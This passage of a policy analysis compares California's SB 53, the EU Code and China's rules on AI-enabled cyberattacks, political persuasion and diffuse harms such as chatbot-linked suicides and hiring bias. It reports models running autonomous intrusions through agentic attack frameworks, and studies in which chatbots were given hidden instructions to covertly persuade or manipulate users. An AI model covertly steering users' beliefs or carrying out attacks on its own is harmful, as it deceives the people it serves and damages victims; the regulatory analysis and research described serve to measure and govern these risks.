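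### What the British and Japanese figures show

On November 24, a blog post by three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Press accounts of the post give no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. As late as September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet surged to match that summer's record number of software fixes.

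According to the NCSC, attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", which security testers originally built for authorized work. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, explains that in such a framework a model plans steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The best known is Artex. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the officials found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. Attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper, because attackers can run the frameworks on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

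Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the monthly number of reports that involved unauthorized access. The daily averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
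| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The total was 2,094 in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The regulator counted about 260 million people affected by the leaks, more than twice Japan's population, because it counts someone again each time their data leaks.

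These are counts of reports, not attacks. When a company outsources its data processing, both it and the contractor may report the same event, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients could produce many reports. The figures also leave out most of finance and telecommunications, which report through other agencies, and this makes them too low.

The regulator's table doesn't mention AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. In a paper of October 26, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described attackers searching the country's public websites exhaustively and stealing personal data soon after getting in. The office considered it highly likely that they used AI to study and break into their targets (ScanNetSecurity, 2026). In a longer alert on November 5, it repeated this assessment but blamed the leaks on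 poor basic security, such as badly configured websites and software that no longer receives updates. The office gave no number of AI-assisted cases, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site.

The British and Japanese evidence is consistent in both timing and the kind of weakness attackers exploited. It supports the view that AI contributed to the increase, but not any particular estimate of how much.

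### Does a person who picks the target oversee the attack?

SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A case from Argentina shows how hard this test can be to apply. An attacker chose a healthcare organization and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how. Ninety minutes later, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described the case at a conference, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

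A lawyer for the state could argue that oversight, intervention and supervision are things a person does while work is under way, and that nobody did any of them for ninety minutes. A developer's lawyer would answer that choosing the victim and ordering the attack are the most meaningful decisions in the crime. The legislative history helps the developer, because lawmakers removed an earlier version's reference to models that merely assist an attack, but the statute's words favor the state, at least for the break-in. If the attacker then took over and stole the records by hand, the state would have a much weaker case. Some of the British attacks could have become either kind of case, because they left the attackers with a foothold that agents or humans could use for further work.

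Whether an attack meets California's definition could even depend on a setting in the attacker's software, because the tools that guide a model through an attack can specify when a human operator must step in. An attack falls outside the definition if the attacker approves every step, but it may fall within the definition if the attacker leaves the model to run unattended, even though the victim loses the same amount.

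Many of the autumn attacks probably fall outside the statute, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Loui mentioned older open models such as DeepSeek's, which are almost certainly below that threshold. Attacks that used illegally resold access could still be covered, because the reseller may be selling a frontier model.

### Forty attacks of $50 million

Suppose forty companies each lose $50 million in property to attacks that a frontier model carried out entirely on its own. The losses total $2 billion, but California's threshold is more than $1 billion from a single incident. At least 21 of the attacks would have to count as one incident to meet it.

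Very few individual attacks come near that figure. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) cites an estimate that the ransomware attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer, one of the best-known British cases of 2025, cost more than £300 million (roughly $400 million). Some of that was presumably lost sales, which probably don't count as property damage in California.

The forty attacks could have several things in common, and the statute doesn't explain which of them would make the attacks one incident.

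| What the attacks share | One incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Almost certainly not | Every misuse of a popular model would belong to one incident, so "single" would exclude nothing |
| The same software flaw | Probably not | A flaw makes attacks possible but isn't itself an event |
| The same attacker and plan | Unclear | Lawmakers deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" |
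| The same self-spreading program | Probably | One release leads to all the damage, as with a pathogen |
| The same break-in at a shared supplier | Probably | One intrusion leads to all the damage |

A shared flaw probably doesn't make the forty losses one incident, although it is the most tempting reason to combine them, since one repair might have prevented them all. If forty burglars discover over a few months that a brand of lock opens with a paper clip, the police will record forty burglaries. Insurers have argued about similar questions for decades. Policies that group losses by "originating cause" usually combine more of them than policies that group losses by "event", and "incident" is closer in meaning to "event".

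On November 13, an attack on a shared supplier in Japan, the company Plaid's online service KARTE, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies had lost $455,000 in property, that one attack would have crossed California's threshold. Such breaches are becoming more common. A survey by MM Research Institute, cited in the same article, found fewer than ten breaches a month at business cloud services until the summer and 52 in November, about a fifth of all the breaches it counted that month.

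It is also unclear how to count stolen data as lost or damaged property, because a company still has its customer records after someone copies them. Ryohin Keikaku, which owns the Muji stores, disclosed in November that about 27 million records may have leaked through its app. To reach $1 billion, the loss or damage would have to be about $37 per record, and SB 53 contains no method for setting that value. If criminals later used the records to defraud customers, a court might treat each fraud as a separate incident.

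California has a reasonable argument for not adding up every loss. Criminals have used email to steal far more than a billion dollars over the years, and a law that treated all such losses as one harm would make almost any popular technology a catastrophic risk. Other laws also apply to these losses. Japan's privacy statute, for example, requires companies to secure personal data and supervise their contractors, and the National Cybersecurity Office identified failures to do both.

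But the NCSC's findings show that assessing incidents one at a time can miss AI's main effect, which may be to make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent. A developer could correctly conclude that its model will never cause a billion-dollar incident and say nothing in its SB 53 documents about the model making $50 million attacks ten times as common.

### The same attacks under the EU Code and Framework 3.0

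The EU Code's entry on cyber offence includes help for human hackers, so it doesn't depend on whether the attacker in Argentina was supervising. It also doesn't require a developer to decide whether forty attacks are one incident.

The entry is limited to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. Forty attacks on forty companies are large-scale in total, but it is less clear that they are sophisticated, because the NCSC found attackers using default passwords and login details left in public code. The attacks in the Japanese alert are closer to sophisticated, because in some cases AI may have combined several weaknesses that security checks had rated as fairly minor to create a route into the system.

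If a developer's highest danger tier requires a model to break into one well-defended network, a model that can break into forty badly defended ones may never reach that tier. The developer could avoid this by adding a tier based on volume, measured for example by how many ordinary companies a model can break into in a day and at what cost.

The AI Act gives frequent losses more weight than SB 53 does because its definition of risk includes probability. In a simple calculation, forty attacks a year at $50 million each have the same expected loss as one a year at $2 billion. In California, only the $2 billion attack can count as catastrophic, even if the smaller ones are certain to happen. Europe's rules still miss part of the autumn wave, because some older open models probably also fall below the EU compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is lower than California's.

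TC260's entry on the spread of attack capability in Framework 3.0 most closely matches what the NCSC saw. In it, TC260 warns that AI makes attacks larger, more persistent and harder to detect. The NCSC observed the first two effects but not the third, because the attack frameworks generate so much traffic that defenders can easily notice them. Its officials cautioned that later versions might be quieter.

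The British and Chinese authorities differ more on defense. In its entry on lagging defenses, TC260 warns that conventional protection faces "structural failure" (结构性失效) and that uneven AI development will upset the balance of security between those with AI and those without it. The NCSC says established controls still work and could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Both can be right, since the NCSC was describing attacks on organizations that had neglected basic security, while TC260 was anticipating attacks that adapt to defenses.

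| | California | EU Code | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps a human hacker | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model attacks on its own | Covered | Covered | Covered, in a separate entry |
| Minimum size | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | "Large-scale" and "sophisticated", with no figure | None |
| Do separate attacks add up? | Only within a single incident | Probably | They count without being added |

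TC260's entries cover all forty attacks without any arithmetic, but they aren't binding.

### The warning from Europe's financial authorities

Financial regulators were already worried about connected losses before the autumn. On June 25, 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, adopted a formal warning titled *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The board found that frontier models can discover software flaws, write the code to exploit them and carry out complete attacks by themselves. Writing such code used to take experts days or weeks, but a model can do it in minutes or hours.

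The board was especially concerned about the process for fixing software flaws. A software company often has 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it makes it public, and a bank then tests the fix before installing it. If models find many critical flaws at once, banks may have to choose between staying exposed and installing less-tested fixes that could cause outages. The board expected AI to strengthen defenses too, but only gradually, and expected attackers to gain more in the short to medium term.

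It also identified three imbalances that frontier models make worse:

- between the EU and the countries where the leading developers are based
- between attackers, whose costs fall, and defenders, who have to keep services running and follow regulations
- between well-resourced financial institutions and weaker ones, any of which could endanger the rest.

The board asked supervisors to ensure that payment systems and market infrastructure are adequately protected and that the boards of financial companies take responsibility for the risk and invest in reducing it. It called for measures to give the EU timely access to new frontier models and promised to review the danger every quarter. The European Central Bank had already told the largest banks to prepare action plans by October 31. The board set no limits on the models. It listed AI developers among those who must take part in a coordinated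 response but gave them no specific task.

Later events only partly supported the warning. In November, Johnson reported on outages that seemed to result partly from the rush to fix flaws AI had found, much as the board had feared. But the attacks the NCSC described used old weaknesses and cheap models, whereas the board had focused on new flaws and the most capable models.

The board uses "systemic" differently from the AI Act. In finance, a risk is systemic when trouble at one institution can spread to others until the system stops working or people lose confidence in it. If an attack stops a payment system for a day, a bank that doesn't receive its money may be unable to pay a second bank, which then can't pay a third. Under the AI Act, harm spreads from a model down the value chain rather than from one victim to the next, and the victims need not be connected. The board's warning includes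 both meanings, because it also borrows the Act's term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

If the forty victims were unrelated shops and factories, financial supervisors would probably not consider the attacks a systemic event, even if losses reached $2 billion. The developer of the model behind the attacks might still have to treat them as evidence of a systemic risk under the AI Act. If the only victim were a clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers in a financial market, supervisors could consider a $50 million attack systemic within hours. California would still count only lost or damaged property.

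## Persuasion, propaganda and public opinion

California, the EU and China disagree more about the harm from campaigns that change what millions of people believe than about weapons, hacking or loss of control. Such a campaign may not leave damaged systems or missing money, which officials can try to add up after a cyberattack.

SB 53 does not list manipulation among the pathways to catastrophic harm. As Goodwin points out, the law focuses on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as misinformation. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must assess. China treats information itself as a security matter and has binding rules, in addition to the Framework, on what public chatbots may tell people.

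California's law covers some deception that takes property, because its list of crimes includes theft by false pretense. A model that acted alone and tricked investors out of more than $1 billion in a single incident would qualify. Tricking ten million voters about a candidate's record would not, because a vote isn't property.

Whether California has left out a serious danger depends on how well models persuade people and how often they get the chance.

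### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, produced 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

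| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had voted on the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

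The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Those claims had about the same association with persuasion whether they were accurate or not, and participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt lied to.

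The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations in the fourth experiment.

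*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade.

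They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them a chatbot much like the commercial ones. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
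- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers then treated a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The plausible range for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on the vote could be zero. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect from covert persuasion of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

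The result was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40 percent of the group never encountered the message.

People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more, so lack of exposure wasn't the whole explanation. The messages were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

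Members of the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, users quickly noticed when Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

### From one conversation to an election

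The two main experiments are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a conversation persuades someone who has already agreed to have it, while Velez and colleagues also accounted for how rarely such conversations happen. Even persuasive conversations will have little overall effect if few people have them.

The field experiment is the better evidence on whether a chatbot could secretly swing public opinion, and it points to a small effect. A small effect could still decide a close election, since 1 point among 20 million voters who use the same chatbot is 200,000 people. But this assumes that the 1-point effect is real and would carry over to a vote people care about. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive questions.

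Open persuasion could achieve the same shift while reaching far fewer people. At 21 points per conversation, a company would need to draw about one user in 21 into such a conversation to move the whole group by 1 point. It would have to do this shortly before the vote, because if the effect faded as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of it would remain after several months.

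People rarely start political conversations with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, not people, so someone who uses a chatbot every day could still have a political conversation before an election.

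The field experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers gave their chatbot a restrained instruction and didn't train it to be more persuasive. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

The Code's definition covers "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. Influencing a minister or a central banker might take only one long conversation at the right moment, rather than millions of conversations. The experiments with debaters and canvassers are closer to that situation, but they don't show that such an attempt would work, because the participants were ordinary survey volunteers and ministers have advisers.

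### China's 31 content risks

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators if its service can shape public opinion or mobilize people. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, Article 4 of the Measures also makes "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal values, an explicit test of compliance.

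The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). TC260 proposed and manages the standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on an earlier draft, describes the requirements as practical support for the Measures.

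An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining social stability, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
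| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to mental health |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine |

According to an editor's note to CSET's translation, the earlier draft, also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists some risks that are familiar in most countries, such as biased algorithms and copyright infringement. It also lists risks specific to China's tightly censored internet, such as how to answer questions about the country's political system and history.

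None of the 31 entries in the final standard mentions manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a catch-all entry covers anything else the law prohibits. China's most specific requirements for chatbots therefore address quite different dangers from those that have drawn the most attention to its Framework.

### How a company tests for social stability

The standard sets numerical limits for the political entries, which an assessor can check. A company samples each source of training data, rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the data contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, and then filters what remains.

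For its assessments, the company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks, twice the minimum for each type of discrimination. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When assessors sample the model's raw output, before any other software filters it, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the risks.

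The entry on social stability, which also covers separatism and national unity, must therefore have at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions. At least 20 more questions must check that the model refuses when it should. The company must also specify how its testers will recognize each risk. Even a number such as 90 percent depends on someone's judgment about whether a particular answer undermines social stability.

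The standard is meant to keep chatbots talking about politics within official limits, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss the subject. It also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, including questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that won't explain how the National People's Congress works would fail such a question, though it would presumably fail a different one if it explained how to organize a movement against the Party.

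CSET's editor doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding measures in the final standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### Distorted judgment and forbidden content

China's content rules mainly concern what people read, whereas manipulation concerns how someone changes another person's mind. Printing a pamphlet with an honest argument against the government may be a crime even though it manipulates nobody.

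*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws a similar line between manipulation and rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to think, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails to change their minds.

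The table applies the three sets of rules to four cases. The Chinese column refers to the 31 content risks, because the Framework isn't binding.

| Case | California | EU Code | China's content standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an honest, accurate argument for ending one-party rule | Not covered | Not covered, because it distorts nothing | Very probably forbidden |
| A chatbot secretly steers millions of users toward a lawful tax policy, using only true facts | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
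| A chatbot spreads a false rumor that a large bank is about to fail | Not covered | Covered if it is strategic and reaches a large population | Covered |
| A model acting alone tricks people out of $1.2 billion in a single incident | Covered | Possibly covered | Probably covered, as a violation of others' rights |

The tax case resembles the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If a company gave the same hidden instruction to a chatbot with 100 million users, SB 53 would require nothing. In China, each answer could pass the content test, since basic income isn't a forbidden subject and every fact might be true. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the case almost exactly because it singles out influence that people don't know about or "cannot reasonably detect". The developer would still have to judge whether a shift of about 1 point was an acceptable risk.

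The Code is less clear about open persuasion. Its definition counts persuasion as one means of distorting beliefs, so it doesn't separate rational persuasion from manipulation as firmly as Google's researchers do. Suppose a political party runs a chatbot that openly argues for its program and makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. If all the claims are accurate, this looks like ordinary campaigning at an unusual speed. If a third are false and voters can't tell which, "distortion" is a fair description, even if the party didn't mean to deceive anyone.

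The three sets of rules also differ on government propaganda. If a ministry told a Chinese company to make its chatbot promote official policy, the content standard would give the company no reason to object. In Europe, a developer that had signed the Code would have to assess whether its model enabled such propaganda, whichever government was responsible. California's rules would not cover propaganda by any government.

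### Why California left manipulation out

American free-speech law is the most obvious explanation. The First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is false, and judges are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. They can be suspicious even of laws that only require disclosure. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of AB 587, a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

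A duty to publish an assessment of political manipulation could face the same objection, while a duty to assess whether a model can help make nerve gas looks more like an ordinary product safety rule.

The timing, however, counts against that ruling as the original reason, because the legislature passed SB 1047 without a pathway for manipulation days before the court decided the case. Lawmakers may have had free speech in mind anyway, but the Assembly committee justified SB 53's pathways by marginal risk, the idea that a model now offers what once required an expert. By that reasoning, persuasion has become a stronger candidate for inclusion since 2025, because models have now outperformed expert debaters and canvassers.

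SB 53's severity threshold probably better explains why the law has no manipulation pathway. Even with one, the law would count only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident, and a stolen election might cause none of these. Lawmakers would have had to add a new kind of harm as well as a new pathway, and there is no accepted way to measure damage to public opinion.

California also deals with political deception in separate statutes. A 2018 law forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. A 2024 law requires political committees to label advertisements that AI has generated or substantially altered. A law signed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

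The people in the covert experiment knew they were using a chatbot, but not that it had instructions to change their minds. None of the three laws clearly requires a company to reveal this.

California has tried to go further, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of its 2024 laws on election deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video). One law required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes, which conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other restricted people from distributing them, which violated the First Amendment. A narrow frontier law avoids such challenges, but rulings against other statutes weaken the argument that those statutes will cover manipulation.

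### Elections in Europe, political security in China

European law gives legislators more room to restrict speech, and the AI Act already prohibits some manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which explains why the Code could include manipulation. The drafters seem to have included it because of concern about elections more than fundamental rights in general. They kept manipulation on the mandatory list but removed discrimination, which is also a matter of fundamental rights.

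The Code's first draft included manipulation three weeks before Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The court acted on December 6, 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for one candidate. Such events probably strengthened the existing concern about manipulation.

European officials also worry about people who manipulate the models. In *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that the EU official Chiara Zannini warned about covert attempts to influence chatbots' answers. One method is to plant propaganda online where developers will collect it as training data. The article also describes a report that Russia and China increasingly use AI to manipulate information. A developer could treat LLM grooming as part of harmful manipulation, since its model would spread the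 distortion, though the developer would be a victim as well as a cause.

In China, the Party's concern for political security explains the structure of the content rules well. The standard lists political risks first and requires the most keywords for them, which supports Sheehan and Singer's view of what drives the country's binding AI rules. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, whereas the American and European rules select models by training compute or capability. A small model that millions of people use for news could therefore matter more to a Chinese regulator than a much more capable one inside a laboratory.

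Twenty-three of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard concern discrimination, business, private rights or the quality of answers rather than political security, and many of them would fit easily into a European consumer law. The standard protects individuals in ways that SB 53 doesn't, but it also restricts what they can read.

### Measuring manipulation

Critics of the Code have called manipulation too vague a risk category. In March 2025, Hugging Face argued that the third draft left developers to decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four mandatory risks. It saw no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in online misinformation, and no scientific consensus that would allow a developer to prove it had been careful. It suggested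 moving manipulation to the optional list.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) also found the final wording "too vague", but wanted more in the Code about electoral integrity and civic participation. Either removing the risk or describing it in more detail would reduce the vagueness, so the criticism alone is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

Akbulut and colleagues answer the critics with a method. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions of public policy, finance and health:

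1. Participants rate their belief about a topic from 0 to 100.
2. Some discuss it with the model for at least five turns. A control group reads information cards that favor one side.
3. Everyone gives a final rating.
4. The researchers ask participants to act on their view, first by making a commitment in principle and then by committing money.

The researchers give the model a hidden goal in every discussion. In one version, they tell it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they give it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Comparing the two shows how often the model manipulates people without being told to.

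The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs and actions changed. They found that the model could manipulate when told to and changed beliefs and behavior in these experiments, but how often it used these techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded. A developer therefore can't rely on counting suspicious phrases in transcripts, because a model that uses few of them may still have a large effect.

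This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can measure manipulation, but it doesn't fully answer Hugging Face. The measure of changed beliefs includes the effect of honest arguments as well as manipulative ones, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy. For ethical reasons, they couldn't cause real harm, so the tests can't show how much harm the same techniques would do outside the laboratory. Results also differed between subjects and countries, so one test is a poor guide to a model's effect across the EU.

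There is also no standard test for manipulation that all developers use. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes safety benchmarks for all four of the Code's mandatory risks as still in development. That weakens the case for singling out manipulation as unmeasurable, though cyber offence remains easier to test because a model either breaks into a system or doesn't.

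Under the Code, evaluations should predict what a model does outside the test, and the field experiment shows how hard that is for persuasion. A developer that tested only a single open conversation would have reported a shift of 21 points, while the covert version of the same persuasion produced a shift of about 1 point. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring both how often persuasive content reaches people and how persuasive it is when it does.

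Developers could take this into account by adding a capability tier for models that shift users' opinions by a set amount over several weeks of ordinary use, without users noticing. A tier for models that persuade people better than professionals do would give little warning, because models already do this in text conversations. Testing for gradual shifts before release would be slow and expensive, but the developer could repeat the test with volunteers after release.

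An easier check is to ask a chatbot the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes in its answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could do this, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could then find a hidden instruction without proving that it had changed anyone's mind.

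## Harms spread over many people: chatbot dependence, discrimination and lost jobs

Like shifts in public opinion, some other harms build up one case at a time. Some people come to depend on a chatbot in ways that damage their health. Others miss out on a job because a model gave their application a low score, or because an employer uses a model for work it once gave to beginners. Each of these harms could be very large in total without producing an event that officials could date or investigate.

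### Deaths that families link to chatbots

On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. In one, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide, and the case is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a similar suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

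Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

All of these are allegations. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, so a conversation shortly before a death doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed to it. But the number of people at risk is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users that month, so that is about 1.2 million people. If the chatbot made matters slightly worse for even a small share of them, the total harm could exceed that of many disasters.

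### A few points on a job application

In an experiment published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Jiafu An and three colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly varied the applicants' apparent gender and race. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than similarly qualified candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

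A rejected applicant would never notice a difference that small. But if employers used such a model to screen a million applications from Black men, a 2-point penalty would deny about 20,000 of them a job offer. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different biases.

### Fewer first jobs

The evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work models can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. If the exposed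 occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 89 they actually had. This shortfall of 19 percent was up from 15 percent a year earlier.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks better.

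Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Google economists attributed an earlier version of the findings to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The new data weaken that explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

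For a 2025 Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and covered people who already had jobs, so they provide little evidence about people who applied for a first job in 2026 and didn't get one. The American gap is therefore a serious warning about entry-level hiring, but it doesn't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated.

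### California: no incident and no pathway

Suppose sixty users of one chatbot die by suicide in a year, and investigators conclude that it encouraged all of them. The death toll exceeds California's threshold, but sixty conversations in separate homes are very unlikely to count as a single incident.

The deaths probably wouldn't fit any of the pathways either. The chatbot didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. California law treats encouraging a suicide as a separate felony from murder, and SB 53 doesn't list that felony.

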